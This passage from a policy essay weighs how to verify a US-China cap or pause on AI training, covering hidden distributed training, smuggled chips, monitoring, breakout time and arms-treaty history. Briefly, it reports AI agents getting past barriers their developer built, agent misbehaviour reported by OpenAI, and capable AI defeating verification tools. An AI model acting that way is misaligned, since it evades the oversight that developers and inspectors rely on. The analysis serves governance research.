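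Rahman simulated an evader training a model over ordinary broadband for up to two years, with no more than 16 H100s' worth of computing power at each site. The hardware would cost about $1.6 million for a run of 10²⁴ FLOP at two sites, $31 million for 10²⁵ at 34 sites, and $3.8 billion for 10²⁶ at 4,706 sites. The largest run would waste most of its computation, producing a model about as good as one trained with 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP in a normal data centre.

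Parshall modifies Rahman's simulator, assumes a connection ten times faster, and gets only 298 sites for 10²⁶ FLOP under the same limits on chips and memory, or 131 if the evader can add memory. A sixteenfold gap between two versions of the same model is a good reason not to rely on either. Both estimates are also long extrapolations, since the largest published run of this kind used less than 5 × 10²³ FLOP.

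Parshall's inspection arithmetic is still useful. Suppose each hidden cluster sits behind the electricity meter of a business that uses at least five times as much power as the cluster. The United States has about 235,000 suitable sites. If inspectors visit a random fraction f of them, the chance that they miss all 131 hidden clusters is (1 − f)¹³¹. To get that chance below 5 percent, they must visit about 2.3 percent of the sites, or roughly 2,650 a year for two years. OSHA, the US workplace safety agency, carries out about 30,000 inspections a year.

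Smaller runs are harder to catch this way because fewer sites take part. For 10²⁵ FLOP at 13 sites, Parshall's figure rises to about 24,000 inspections a year. The same formula gives about 91,000 a year for Rahman's two-site run of 10²⁴ FLOP, which is hardly practical. If a 40 percent chance of getting caught were enough to deter the evader, as in the earlier prisoner's dilemma, only about 460 inspections a year would be needed for 10²⁶ FLOP. But the inspectors might not find anything until the run was nearly over.

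In *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025) expect these methods to make training harder to detect and shut down, though they think export controls would still help. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) cites a more sceptical argument from Mueller, that AI computation is "just distributed computing", so governing it would mean controlling computers in general. The same study warns that frontier training runs could stop being physically detectable within a decade if distributed training keeps improving.

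Rahman proposes making evasion more expensive by counting memory as well as speed when deciding which clusters owners must register, because evaders gain a lot from chips with plenty of memory. This would raise the cost of a 10²⁵ FLOP run by about half. Rahman would also rely on other evidence. Using more sites involves more technicians, landlords and electricians, any of whom might report it. Monitoring internet traffic would achieve little, because a site could need less bandwidth than an average American household has.

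This problem matters more for policing companies than for policing China, because a government can put everything on one military base and keep inspectors out, without needing 131 businesses to cooperate.

### Chips missing from the books

Counting chips at the factory doesn't cover those already sold. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, the research group Epoch AI estimated that the world had 20.2 million frontier AI chips and traced 15.7 million of them to a named company. It attributed 1.12 million of the rest to China without identifying the company, and 3.36 million to a mixture of smaller firms and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace most of these, leaving roughly a million unaccounted for.

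Smuggling has made this worse. Scher and colleagues estimate that between 100,000 and 1 million H100s had probably reached China illegally by late 2025. By the arithmetic above, even 100,000 of them could complete a training run of about 3.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 100 days, around 350 times the cap in the draft treaty.

But this would require someone to gather the chips in a few places, where they would draw about 160 MW. Many are presumably scattered among companies that bought them to run ordinary services. Scher and colleagues suggest watching the chip repair trade, running sting operations, and buying smuggled chips or letting owners keep using them in monitored buildings. These measures would work well if Beijing wanted to find the chips, but if it wanted to cheat, the chips would be well suited to that because they have no sales records.

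New chips are probably easier to track than existing ones, at least for now. Koopmanschap and Barten think no country could build a secret factory for frontier AI chips today because the process is too large and complicated, and they expect this will probably remain true for some years. If inspectors couldn't track a factory's output, the draft treaty would require the factory to stop making AI chips. If that worked, the number of missing chips would at least stop growing, and the missing ones would age.

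### Watching declared chips

The owner of a declared data centre could also break the rules by claiming to serve customers with an old model while training a new one. Inspectors therefore need to tell training from inference, the use of a finished model.

On-site inspection is the simplest way to detect cheating. AI Frontiers argues that its proposed inspectors would make it "extremely difficult to conduct unapproved training runs unnoticed". This needs no new technology, just people, cameras, seals and locks. Inspectors could also require slower cables between chips, since ordinary training needs chips to exchange far more data than inference does, although DiLoCo weakens this method too.

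Automatic monitoring would be less intrusive, but most of it is still at the research stage.

- **Power meters.** Training makes a data centre's power draw rise and fall in a regular rhythm. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) describes a detector that looks for this rhythm from outside the chips, and estimates what it would cost an operator to defeat it. The work uses simulated power traces. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) goes a step further with measurements from a real Nvidia H200, including training hidden inside declared inference, though a chip in a laboratory is a long way from a hostile data centre.
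- **Network taps.** *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a gateway that would record a cluster's traffic for later checking in a way both sides could trust. It is a schematic design.
- **Mechanisms on the chips.** Future chips could report their location, need a renewable licence to keep running, or refuse to join large clusters. Scher and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate that versions able to withstand a competent government would take two to five years to develop. They saw no significant progress in the following year and so kept the same estimate. Changing over to new chips might take about four more years, though they hope engineers could retrofit existing ones in one or two.

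Until these tools are ready, the draft treaty has a crude fallback. If inspectors can't tell what a group of chips is doing, the owner must switch them off, and inspectors check that they stay off. Weak monitoring of declared chips would therefore mainly waste money and useful computing power, and wouldn't necessarily let anyone cheat.

Secrecy is the more serious problem. Under the draft treaty, a company planning a run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would have to show inspectors all its training code and give them supervised access to its data, and both American and Chinese inspectors would have to approve the run. A Chinese inspector could learn a good deal about how an American company trains its models, even without being allowed to take away any storage devices. Military and intelligence data centres could have more automated checks and fewer foreign visitors. Governments would probably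 not agree otherwise, but inspections would then be weakest at the sites where a government would be most likely to hide a project.

Amodei's embedded evaluators avoid some of this because each would work inside a single company. Leicht and Singer (2026), in *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?*, call them the most obvious way to check whether companies are pacing. The evaluators would see internal models, logs and messages, and could investigate incidents. This should be enough to check the compute shares that Lifland and colleagues propose. Auditors could check that the company had published a project's code and results, so they wouldn't have to judge whether the project was really about safety.

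An evaluator inside Anthropic can't find a project in a Chinese military laboratory, though, and Beijing would have little reason to believe an evaluator that American companies had chosen. Evaluators therefore work fairly well against cheating between companies but poorly against cheating between countries. Singer adds that the "science of verification is nascent" and that nobody yet knows what would be most useful.

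### What people might reveal

A secret project needs people to build, cool, supply and run it. The draft treaty would protect anyone who reported a violation and offer asylum to them and their families. Rahman reports that the US Senate has passed a narrower measure, a bill that would pay people who report illegal chip exports.

Rahman rates whistleblower programmes as highly effective against companies and other private groups but not very effective against governments. An engineer on a Chinese state project would risk prison, and perhaps the safety of relatives, by contacting a foreign inspector. Scher and colleagues are more hopeful because even a carefully compartmentalised project needs many staff, some of whom may be frightened of what they are building. Spies and intercepted messages might work better than whistleblowers, but governments don't publish what their intelligence agencies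 can detect, so outsiders can't quantify how well these methods would work.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) proposes six layers of verification, based on the chips themselves, sensors outside the chips, or people. Combining methods helps a lot if they fail independently. Three methods that each had a 30 percent chance of exposing a project would together have a 66 percent chance (1 − 0.7³). But a government that can threaten its engineers can also alter its electricity records and turn inspectors away, so the methods would not fail independently against a determined state, and the chance of detection would be lower.

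### The draft treaty as a worked case

Scher and colleagues' draft would require every owner of a cluster with more computing power or memory than 16 H100s to keep it in a declared building. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect few individuals. Each country would have 120 days to find and register its clusters. It would then update the register at least every 90 days and give two weeks' notice before moving any AI chips.

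The search would begin with the largest clusters. The times in this table come from Scher and colleagues, who assume that the chips calculate at lower precision and are kept busier. Their times are therefore about 40% as long as the earlier arithmetic implies.

| Size of cluster, in H100s | Time it needs to reach 10²⁴ FLOP | When authorities should have found it |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1.2 days | Day 1 |
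| 1,000 | 12 days | Day 10 |
| 100 | 117 days | Day 100 |
| 16 | 2 years | Year 2 |

The deadlines roughly match the time each cluster would need to break the cap, which is sensible but leaves almost no room for delay. If authorities took a month to find a 1,000-chip cluster, the cluster could already have finished a forbidden training run. Scher and colleagues expect finding a cluster to be easy at 100,000 chips, probably fairly easy at 10,000, uncertain at 1,000 and quite difficult below 100.

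A country that suspected another of cheating could request a challenge inspection, and the suspected country would have to open the site within 24 hours. The draft allows at most 20 of these inspections a year in each country. That could be enough to follow up good intelligence, but it is far too few for the random searches Parshall describes.

A more basic weakness of the draft is that a challenge inspection needs the consent of every member of the treaty's executive council. At first the only members would be the United States and China, so either could veto an inspection of its own territory. The other side would learn something from a refusal, and both countries would continue their own intelligence operations. But a government could also refuse an inspection to protect an unrelated military secret, so the other side wouldn't know what to conclude.

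Scher and colleagues sketch six stages for adopting all this, starting with joint declarations, shared information and research on verification. Next come secure lines between officials, confidential lists of data centres and advance notice of large training runs. In the third stage the two governments would negotiate the limits and test the inspections, and the treaty would take effect only in the fourth. The last two are for solving the safety problems and then building superintelligence carefully. The incident channel that Trump and Xi agreed on in September 2026 would fit somewhere in the first two stages.

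In the conference version of the draft, Scher and colleagues accept that the treaty would give up beneficial AI, impose costs on industry and financial markets, risk leaking sensitive information, and create some opportunities for authoritarian abuse. They also say it "cedes the U.S. technological lead in AI". The halt might last for decades, and they think the political will for it does not yet exist.

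### Better algorithms and gains after training

All of these methods rely on dangerous models needing many chips. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of capability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a model that takes 29,000 chips 100 days to train today could be trained in the same time with about 3,200 chips two years from now, too few to detect reliably by satellite, and about 360 four years from now. Progress can also come in jumps. By one estimate, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computation needed by a factor of seven on its own.

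The draft restricts research for this reason, though Scher and colleagues admit that such restrictions are "normally a bad idea". Rahman assumes that software would still improve by about 50 percent a year under them. The number of chips would then take more than five years, instead of two, to fall from 29,000 to 3,200.

Checking compliance with a ban on research is harder than counting chips. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading companies employ about 5,000 technical researchers. Inspectors could interview many of them and notice if a group of prominent researchers disappeared from public view. A handful of people with ordinary computers would be much harder to spot. As AI systems do more of the research, tracking human researchers will probably reveal less.

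Developers can also improve a model after its main training, for instance by giving it practice at programming. The draft limits such post-training of existing models to 10²³ FLOP. But by its own figures, 16 H100s could reach that limit in 73 days, and owners of 16 or fewer wouldn't have to register them. Anyone with a copy of a strong open model could therefore break this rule in less than three months without breaking the rule on clusters. Lowering the registration threshold to eight chips, which the draft mentions as a possibility, would only double the time.

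Inference is a further problem, because the treaty would let people keep using existing models. When Scher and colleagues wrote the draft in 2025, those models didn't obviously seem able to help much in building superintelligence, so inspectors could concentrate on training. That assumption is much weaker now that Claude models write most of Anthropic's new code, and a treaty signed today would probably have to cover how companies use their existing models. Scher and colleagues say it is unclear how hard that would be, and that it could become impossible if capabilities kept rising before a treaty took effect.

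More capable models might also help a cheater defeat the inspectors' equipment. Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart write in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) that it may be very difficult to build verification tools that resist highly capable AI. The agents in the Hugging Face incident have already got past barriers their own developer designed.

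## What it would cost to be cheated or overtaken

Inspectors would probably miss some violations of a pause or a cap. Whether the United States could accept that depends on how much a violator could gain before anyone noticed, and on how bad it would be to come second. The argument against limits includes the claims that a violator would gain a large and lasting advantage (premise 3) and that this would be worse than continued competition (premise 4).

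### Breakout time

Breakout time is how long a violator needs, from the start of cheating, to gain an advantage that matters. The term comes from nuclear diplomacy, where it usually means the time a country needs to make enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb. An agreement protects a country that keeps it as long as

time to detect + time to respond < breakout time.

Inspectors therefore don't have to catch every violation. A Chinese university that secretly trained a model with 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP would break Scher and colleagues' cap, but DeepSeek-R1 was trained with twice as much, and anyone can already download it. A missed violation matters if it puts one country ahead and the other can't catch up in time.

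A rival that starts behind has to catch up before it can overtake. Suppose both countries pause when China is nine months behind, and a secret Chinese project then advances half as fast as China's companies would have in the open. Suppose also that the United States needs three months after noticing the project to restart its own training.

| When the United States notices | Position at the restart, if the pause froze a nine-month American lead | Position at the restart, if a cap had already let China draw level |
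|---|---|---|
| After 6 months | United States 4.5 months ahead | China 4.5 months ahead |
| After 12 months | United States 1.5 months ahead | China 7.5 months ahead |
| After 24 months | China 4.5 months ahead | China 13.5 months ahead |

If the United States had a nine-month lead, it could take 15 months to notice that China was cheating and still resume training level with it, but with no lead it would fall behind as soon as the cheating started. Inspectors would therefore have to detect cheating much faster under a cap that lasts long enough for China to reach it than under a short pause. Breakout time also shrinks if both countries keep buying chips while training is stopped, as they do in Gan's model.

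### How far behind Chinese models are

Estimates of the gap between American and Chinese models range from almost nothing to more than a year, mostly because people measure different things. Several compare closed models, available only through the developer's service, with open-weight models, which anyone can download. Chinese companies make most of the best open-weight models, so the comparison is a passable stand-in for the gap between the two countries.

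Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, used an index that puts models from different years on a common scale. He took the score of the best open-weight model and counted the days since a publicly available closed model first matched it. On 3 December, the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, with 337 points. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that score 93 days earlier. The gap was 64 days when Moonshot published the weights on 4 November, and it grows by a day each day until somebody releases a better open model.

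Others have used different measures. Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into its own index. The British government's AI Security Institute tests models' hacking ability, most recently in *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026). Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) compares the length of the tasks models can finish. Dan Wang of the Hoover Institution, a think tank at Stanford, gives an overall judgement in Freedom Frequency's *America and China*.

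| Source and date | What it compares | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, since 2023 | Chinese and American models | 7 months on average, between 4 and 14 |
| Epoch AI, since January 2026 | Open-weight and closed models | 4 months on average |
| AISI, July 2026 | Open-weight and closed models, on hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| Mozilla, September 2026 | Open-weight and closed models, on task length | About 4.4 months |
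| Freedom Frequency, November 2026 | Chinese and American labs | 6 to 9 months |
| Raschka, 3 December 2026 | Best open-weight model and closed models | 93 days |

Mozilla puts the gap between closed and open models at 4.4 months, based on the length of the tasks they can handle. Closed models could handle tasks 1.74 times as long as open ones could, which is 0.8 of a doubling. The length closed models can handle doubles every 5.5 months, and 0.8 × 5.5 is 4.4.

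Stanford's AI Index is the source of the 2.7 percent gap that Qi cites, but according to Business Today (2026), it reported in April that the gap had "effectively closed" and that the two countries had "traded the lead multiple times since early 2025". This conflicts with Epoch AI's finding that American companies have made every frontier model since 2023. A small percentage gap in scores can also correspond to a delay of months. Kimi K3.1 Pro, for example, scores only 8 percent below the best American model on Raschka's index.

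A lead of three to nine months fits most of this evidence. But assessing the risk of breakout requires comparing each side's best models, including private ones, and nobody outside the companies can do that. Raschka points out that labs may have reached these scores earlier with private models. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper on competition with China, says that Chinese labs also seem to be keeping more of their best work private.

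### The gap in computing power

The American lead in chips is bigger than its lead in models and probably harder to lose. In October 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the United States had acquired 72 percent of the world's AI computing power since 2022, and 78 percent of what was added in the first half of 2026. Epoch relied mainly on customs records, which work well because nearly all advanced AI chips are packaged in Taiwan, according to Yam News' *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成* (2026). China had about 18 percent of the chips but only about 10 percent of the computing power, because it relies more on weaker chips.

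Those figures imply an American advantage of a little over seven to one, which is also Wang's estimate. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack 2026) puts it at nine to one. Anthropic cites one study projecting about eleven to one if Washington tightens its controls, and another projecting that the Chinese chipmaker Huawei will produce 4 percent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2 percent in 2027.

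Parrack, of the research organisation Forethought, thinks this would let American labs pace development without falling behind. He estimates that a leading American lab has about 3.5 times as much compute as its Chinese counterpart, which would make its research about 1.9 times as fast if their models were equally good. The gain is roughly the square root of 3.5 because some experiments have to wait for the results of others. An American lab could therefore match a Chinese lab's pace of research with a fraction of its own chips and use the rest for safety, security and serving customers.

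If speed grows with the square root of computing power, the half-speed secret project in the table above would need a quarter of China's computing power, which would be extremely hard to hide. Koopmanschap and Barten thought outsiders could not rule out a hidden site with 100,000 H100s. If the average chip in Epoch AI's worldwide count of 20.2 million is about as fast as an H100, such a site would hold around 5 percent of China's computing power. It would advance at about 22 percent of normal speed and need more than three years to make up nine months. Four such sites would double the speed. This estimate is rough, and stolen algorithms could shorten the time a lot, but it suggests that premise 3 holds only if the secret project is very large or the pause is very long.

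One objection Parrack considers is that China might pool its chips in one national project while American companies kept competing. If the largest American lab had a quarter of American compute, it would have 2.25 times as much as the pooled Chinese project, and its research would be only 1.5 times as fast. The argument also depends on export controls continuing to work. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) says democracies have only "a narrow window to pull ahead".

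### Does American restraint slow China too?

On 8 September 2026, three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of distilling American models (training their own models on the American models' answers) on an "industrial scale", according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026). Anthropic says Chinese labs use thousands of fraudulent accounts to get around its restrictions.

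Distillation is common and not in itself illegal, though OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to use it to build competing models. *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (Reuters, 2026) reports that Chinese officials defended it as a standard technique in talks with the Americans in July. The article also cites an unnamed American official, who said Washington saw distillation as the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap with American ones, and two people familiar with Chinese developers, who called it one factor among several. Each side has an obvious motive for its view, and no public evidence settles the matter.

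How much of its lead the United States would lose by pausing depends partly on how much Chinese progress comes from copying new American models. A six-month American pause would cut a nine-month lead to three months if Chinese developers kept up their speed. But if a third of their progress came from copying, they would advance only four months during the pause, and the lead would shrink to five.

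The pause would not hurt Chinese developers at once, because they could keep distilling existing models. But copying alone can only bring a follower close to the leader, not past it. So the pause should have a weak effect while China is far behind and a stronger one as it catches up, which is when Americans would be most worried about being overtaken.

This creates a problem for the official's position, because the more China depends on copying, the less progress it could make during an American pause. Someone who believes Chinese labs mostly copy could still object that they would catch up, but has less reason to think they would pull ahead. Cutting off the copying would also slow them down. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, reports that Chinese models could fall as much as nine months behind because of export controls, a crackdown on distillation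 and the state of China's own chips.

Theft is a greater danger than distillation because a stolen model could give China the whole lead overnight. Citing a 2024 RAND study, Parrack argues that the labs are not on course to protect themselves against a determined government. A pause that gave them time to improve their security could therefore preserve more of the lead than it lost.

### Anthropic's six weeks

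Anthropic delayed its next model by at least six weeks, partly to improve security. In the passage StanislavKrym quotes, Amodei says the company moved pretraining, the main stage of training, from November to January. He called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) reports that he might extend the delay if progress by January disappoints him.

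Stopping all American AI research for those six weeks would have used up between an eighth and a quarter of a 6-to-12-month lead. But only one company delayed one stage of its work, and its researchers kept working. The AI Futures Project modelled the effect and found that dangerous capabilities would arrive a median of two to three days later, or about 1 percent of a nine-month lead. Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates the delay.

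Amodei also proposed that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable new model for AI research, and said Anthropic would try a 14-day wait. These waits have a much larger effect in the same project's modelling.

| Measure | Median delay until AI fully automates AI research | Median delay until AI can do nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
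| 60- to 90-day wait | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |

In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) used the project's model to estimate that the shorter wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days and a 60-day wait would delay it by 126. The effect is modest because researchers can keep using the previous AI model, which is only slightly worse. Lifland's estimates assume that the wait applies to every improvement throughout the period of rapid progress, so one company's experiment would achieve less.

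Amodei may be right that a six-week delay is a real sacrifice for Anthropic, which could lose customers to OpenAI. But the delay is tiny for the country and could not plausibly give China the lead. By the same modelling, it would also give safety researchers very little extra time.

### The case that coming second would be disastrous

Anthropic's *2028* makes the fullest recent case for staying ahead, though the company has a commercial interest in keeping Chinese competitors back. Part of its case is about repression. Authoritarian governments have always needed people to watch, inform on and arrest others, and those people sometimes refuse. Capable AI could do much of the watching. The paper cites Xinjiang, where Chinese security agencies already combine facial recognition, biometric data and communications monitoring, and it notes that China sells such tools to other autocrats.

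This is a good reason to dread a world in which the Communist Party leads AI development, but it is a weaker argument for an American lead than it seems. A government can automate censorship with a nine-month-old model. If China stays nine months behind, its police still get each new ability, nine months late. A cap that China obeyed would limit those abilities for as long as it lasted, although existing models would remain available.

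The military and cyber argument depends more directly on who builds a capability first. According to Anthropic, China's armed forces already use DeepSeek models to coordinate swarms of unmanned vehicles. A government could deploy a new capability within weeks. Anthropic gave selected partners early access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that can find software flaws and chain them into attacks. With its help, the makers of the Firefox browser fixed more security bugs in April 2026 than in all of 2025. If a Chinese lab had built such a model first, Chinese intelligence could have used those flaws before anyone fixed them.

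Such a lead may not last long. Moonshot claimed in July that Kimi K3 was comparable to the best American models, according to Chris McGuire in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition*. British and American government testers found it weaker at hacking. Kimi K3 scored 32.2 percent, against an average of 76.2 percent for top American models, according to *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026). But its successor, released in October, performed about as well as Claude Mythos 5 on three of AISI's simulated networks. Anthropic had released Mythos 5 in June, so defenders had roughly four months' warning.

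A lead could also compound. More compute lets a lab run more experiments and find better algorithms, and Anthropic expects this to speed up as AI does more of the research. Suppose research becomes three times as fast once a lab's models reach a certain level, and China reaches that level nine months after the United States. In those nine months, American labs make as much progress as they would have made in 27 months at the old pace. When China speeds up too, it is still nine months behind by the calendar, but the difference in capability has tripled. If a country that cheated reached that level first, a few months' advantage could be worth far more than it would be today.

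Whether it would let one country dominate the other is much less clear. James Fearon, a political scientist who contributed to the work by Kreps and colleagues, argues that even very advanced AI would not free a country from the fear of nuclear retaliation. To disarm a rival safely, the country would have to destroy almost every warhead at once, using a plan it could never test realistically. The rival could use decoys, move weapons at random and keep its control systems off any network. If Fearon is right, China could overtake the United States and become richer and better armed, but it still could not safely invade. He worries more that AI will help small groups make biological or chemical weapons.

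Anthropic dislikes the word "race" because it suggests a finish line after which one side has won for good, whereas Anthropic expects a continuing contest. That expectation is hard to reconcile with the claim that one successful violation would decide everything. But a long period of Chinese dominance could still do great harm, even if it weren't permanent.

### Losing the race and losing control

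Safety advocates reply that whoever builds a superintelligence nobody can control has won nothing. A system that escapes its developers would endanger Americans and Chinese alike, whichever country built it. The evidence for this danger comes mostly from smaller incidents. Parrack reports that OpenAI has notified more than 100 organisations of misbehaviour by its agents. These incidents show that a leading American lab can lose track of what its systems are doing, though not that a catastrophe is likely.

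Someone who fears China can accept this and still want America to build first because they think American labs are more careful. Anthropic offers as evidence that only 3 of 13 leading Chinese labs published any safety evaluation results in 2025. It also cites tests in which American government testers used a common trick for getting around safeguards. A DeepSeek model complied with 94 percent of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for American models. This large difference concerns misuse by people, but a model that refuses to help a criminal can still be dangerous if it pursues aims of its own. Careless Chinese labs are also a reason to want an agreement that restrains them.

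The two risks affect each other. Anthropic argues that a close race would push companies and governments to skimp on safety, while a comfortable lead would let the leader slow down. Many safety advocates would agree, but the lead helps only if the leader does slow down. Miles Brundage, another contributor to Kreps and colleagues, thinks rivalry is already making companies cut corners. Sarah Kreps worries more about a long period in which governments can't tell how capable their rivals are, and suggests that faster and more open development might be safer. Her argument counts against a long pause with poor inspections, but much less against one that lets each side see what the other is doing.

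A simple comparison shows what each side has to believe. Leaving aside the benefits of AI, an agreement is worth signing if

(fall in the chance of losing control) × (harm of losing control) > (rise in the chance of being overtaken) × (harm of being overtaken).

Suppose an agreement would cut the chance of losing control of AI from 10 percent to 5 percent but raise the chance that China overtakes the United States from 10 percent to 25 percent. The United States should sign only if losing control would be more than three times as bad as being overtaken. Somebody who thinks that loss of control means human extinction, and that Chinese dominance would be terrible but survivable, would probably sign. Somebody who shares Bessent's view, that nothing else would matter if China pulled away, would not sign. If the agreement instead cut the chance of losing control from 30 percent to 10 percent,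 the United States should sign even if the two outcomes were equally bad.

Opponents of limits must therefore believe at least one of three things: that loss of control is unlikely, that a limit would barely reduce the risk, or that Chinese dominance would be nearly as bad. Advocates must believe that the danger is substantial and, though this is discussed less, that the extra time would make AI much safer. If nobody learned how to control advanced AI during a five-year pause, the pause would only postpone the danger, while giving a violator five years to keep developing AI.

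Nobody can measure these chances well. But premise 4 is doubtful if it means that being overtaken is worse than competing, no matter how the competition turns out. That claim depends on a low estimate of the chance of losing control, and officials who call the danger a hoax have not produced such an estimate that others could check.

### What to do about a violator

The obvious response to cheating is to leave the agreement and start training again. How well this works depends on how quickly companies can restart. It might take weeks if they have kept their chips running, their customers served and their researchers together, but much longer if they have dismissed the researchers and sold the chips. The same readiness would also help a country that wanted to cheat, so an agreement has to balance the ability to respond quickly against the need to slow down cheaters.

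American chips would help the US catch up after a restart. Parrack estimates that a leading American lab would do research 1.9 times as fast as its Chinese counterpart, so it would gain 0.9 months every month and make up a 4.5-month deficit in five months. That is optimistic, because the estimate assumes the two labs have equally good models, and a lab that had cheated successfully would have better ones to help with its research.

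Washington could also tighten export controls, which still have gaps. Anthropic cites reports that Alibaba and ByteDance train their best models on American chips in Southeast Asia, which is possible because the law covers the sale of chips but not remote access to them. China's chipmakers also depend on foreign companies to service some of their machines. Closing these gaps would hurt China, but Anthropic wants to close them now, and Washington couldn't then threaten to close them later as a penalty. If an agreement relaxed some controls in return for compliance, Washington could threaten to reimpose them.

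Controls act slowly, since China could keep using the chips it already had, and some chips get past them. Juniewicz's *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* compares the two countries' customs records for 2024 and 2025. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded $0.6 billion of server exports to China. It would be surprising if smuggling accounted for none of the difference, though the records don't prove it.

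Sanctions on the companies and officials involved would have similar limits. They might deter a firm that sells abroad, but a military project has few foreign customers to lose. China can also retaliate, as it did in 2025 by restricting exports of rare earths, metals that American manufacturers need. Both penalties would be better at deterring cheating than at stopping a project that is months from success.

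If nothing else could stop a violator in time, the United States might threaten to sabotage the violator's data centres through cyberattacks, covert action or, at the extreme, missile strikes. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* predicts that data centres will attract adversaries who want to harm a rival. The threat could make breakout time less important, because a country would have less reason to start a project it expected to lose to sabotage.

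Sabotage without war has some precedent. Around 2010 the Stuxnet computer worm, which experts widely attribute to the United States and Israel, wrecked about 1,000 Iranian centrifuges, and Iran did not respond with an open attack. But China would be a riskier target, because it has hundreds of nuclear weapons and Iran had none. China might also attack American data centres, which are large and easy to find, if it believed, rightly or wrongly, that an American company was cheating.

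Karl Mueller, in the same collection as Fearon, stresses that leaders' beliefs about AI matter as much as what it can do. Even if no AI could disarm a nuclear power, a government that feared such an AI was coming might attack first. It might also attack covertly, and the victim would then struggle to prove who was responsible or to threaten a convincing punishment. These dangers exist even without an agreement, since a country losing an open race has the same reason to attack the country ahead. They are therefore drawbacks of unrestrained competition as well as of a limit that depends on sabotage.

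Mueller describes three ways to prevent such attacks: protecting the facilities, threatening retaliation, and reassuring the rival, for example by sharing technology or letting it see what is happening. Hardening and hiding data centres against attack also makes them harder to inspect under an agreement. Reassuring the rival doesn't create this problem, and inspections could provide some of the reassurance.

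## What arms treaties with authoritarian states show

American governments negotiated arms limits with the Soviet Union for decades, despite trusting its leaders very little. The Soviet Union, and later Russia, kept some of the resulting treaties and broke others. That record is the best available evidence on whether an authoritarian rival would cheat (premise 1) and whether the United States would notice in time (premise 2). But most of the treaties concerned nuclear weapons, and AI differs from them in ways that affect inspection.

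### The Biological Weapons Convention: no inspections

The United States renounced biological weapons in November 1969 and soon destroyed its stocks. Britain proposed a worldwide ban, which the Soviet Union opposed until 1971. According to CISSM, a security research centre at the University of Maryland, Soviet and American negotiators then removed the British draft's ban on research and its provisions for on-site inspection. Their treaty, the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, forbids countries to develop, make or stockpile biological weapons. A country that suspects another of cheating can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

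The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention and then enlarged its biological weapons programme. Much of the work went on inside Biopreparat, an organisation that supposedly made medicines and vaccines. The Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program* describes a project called Hunter, which tried to combine bacteria with viruses so that killing the bacteria with an antibiotic would release the viruses.

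Western governments suspected that the Soviet Union had a secret biological weapons programme. In 1979 anthrax from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed bad meat, and American officials could not prove otherwise. Much better evidence came in October 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of one of Biopreparat's four main institutes, defected. The University of Maryland (2013) lists him as the programme's first major defector. History News Network's *Cracking open the Soviet biological weapons system, 1990* describes Kremlin documents showing that Soviet officials chose to continue the cover-up even after he had begun to talk. Most of what outsiders know still comes from former Biopreparat staff, and the National Defense University notes that even the managers among them were not cleared to know about top-level decisions.

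This case is the strongest historical support for premise 1, because an authoritarian government signed a ban, saw its main rival disarm, and cheated for about two decades. It also gives reason to doubt that whistleblowers would expose a violation quickly, since the programme employed tens of thousands of people and 17 years passed before a senior scientist reached the West.

The Soviet violation is weaker evidence about a treaty with inspections, since nobody had a right to inspect Soviet sites. UN inspectors had that right in Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War, and they got the government to admit that it had made biological weapons, though they also had the backing of the coalition that had just defeated it. The Soviet violation also did the United States less harm than it might have, because American nuclear weapons still deterred an attack. That offers little reassurance to someone who expects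 a secret AI project to overturn the military balance.

### The 1963 test ban: leaving out what nobody could check

The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union began negotiating a ban on nuclear tests in 1958. They stopped testing while they talked, which is probably the closest nuclear precedent for an AI pause. *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford, 2003) describes the pressure on both sides to resume. The Soviet Union did so in 1961, with a large series of tests that it had evidently prepared in advance, and the United States followed within weeks. The Soviet Union resumed openly, so the break was easy to detect, but its preparations gave it a head start.

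Underground explosions made a permanent ban on nuclear tests hard to verify. Each country could detect explosions in the air, in space or under water from far away, but an underground explosion could look like an earthquake, and telling the two apart might require an on-site inspection. In early 1963 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, offered three inspections a year, while the United States wanted seven. Daley (2026) points out in *Proving the Negative* that both numbers were political judgements about how much doubt to accept, rather than figures from seismologists.

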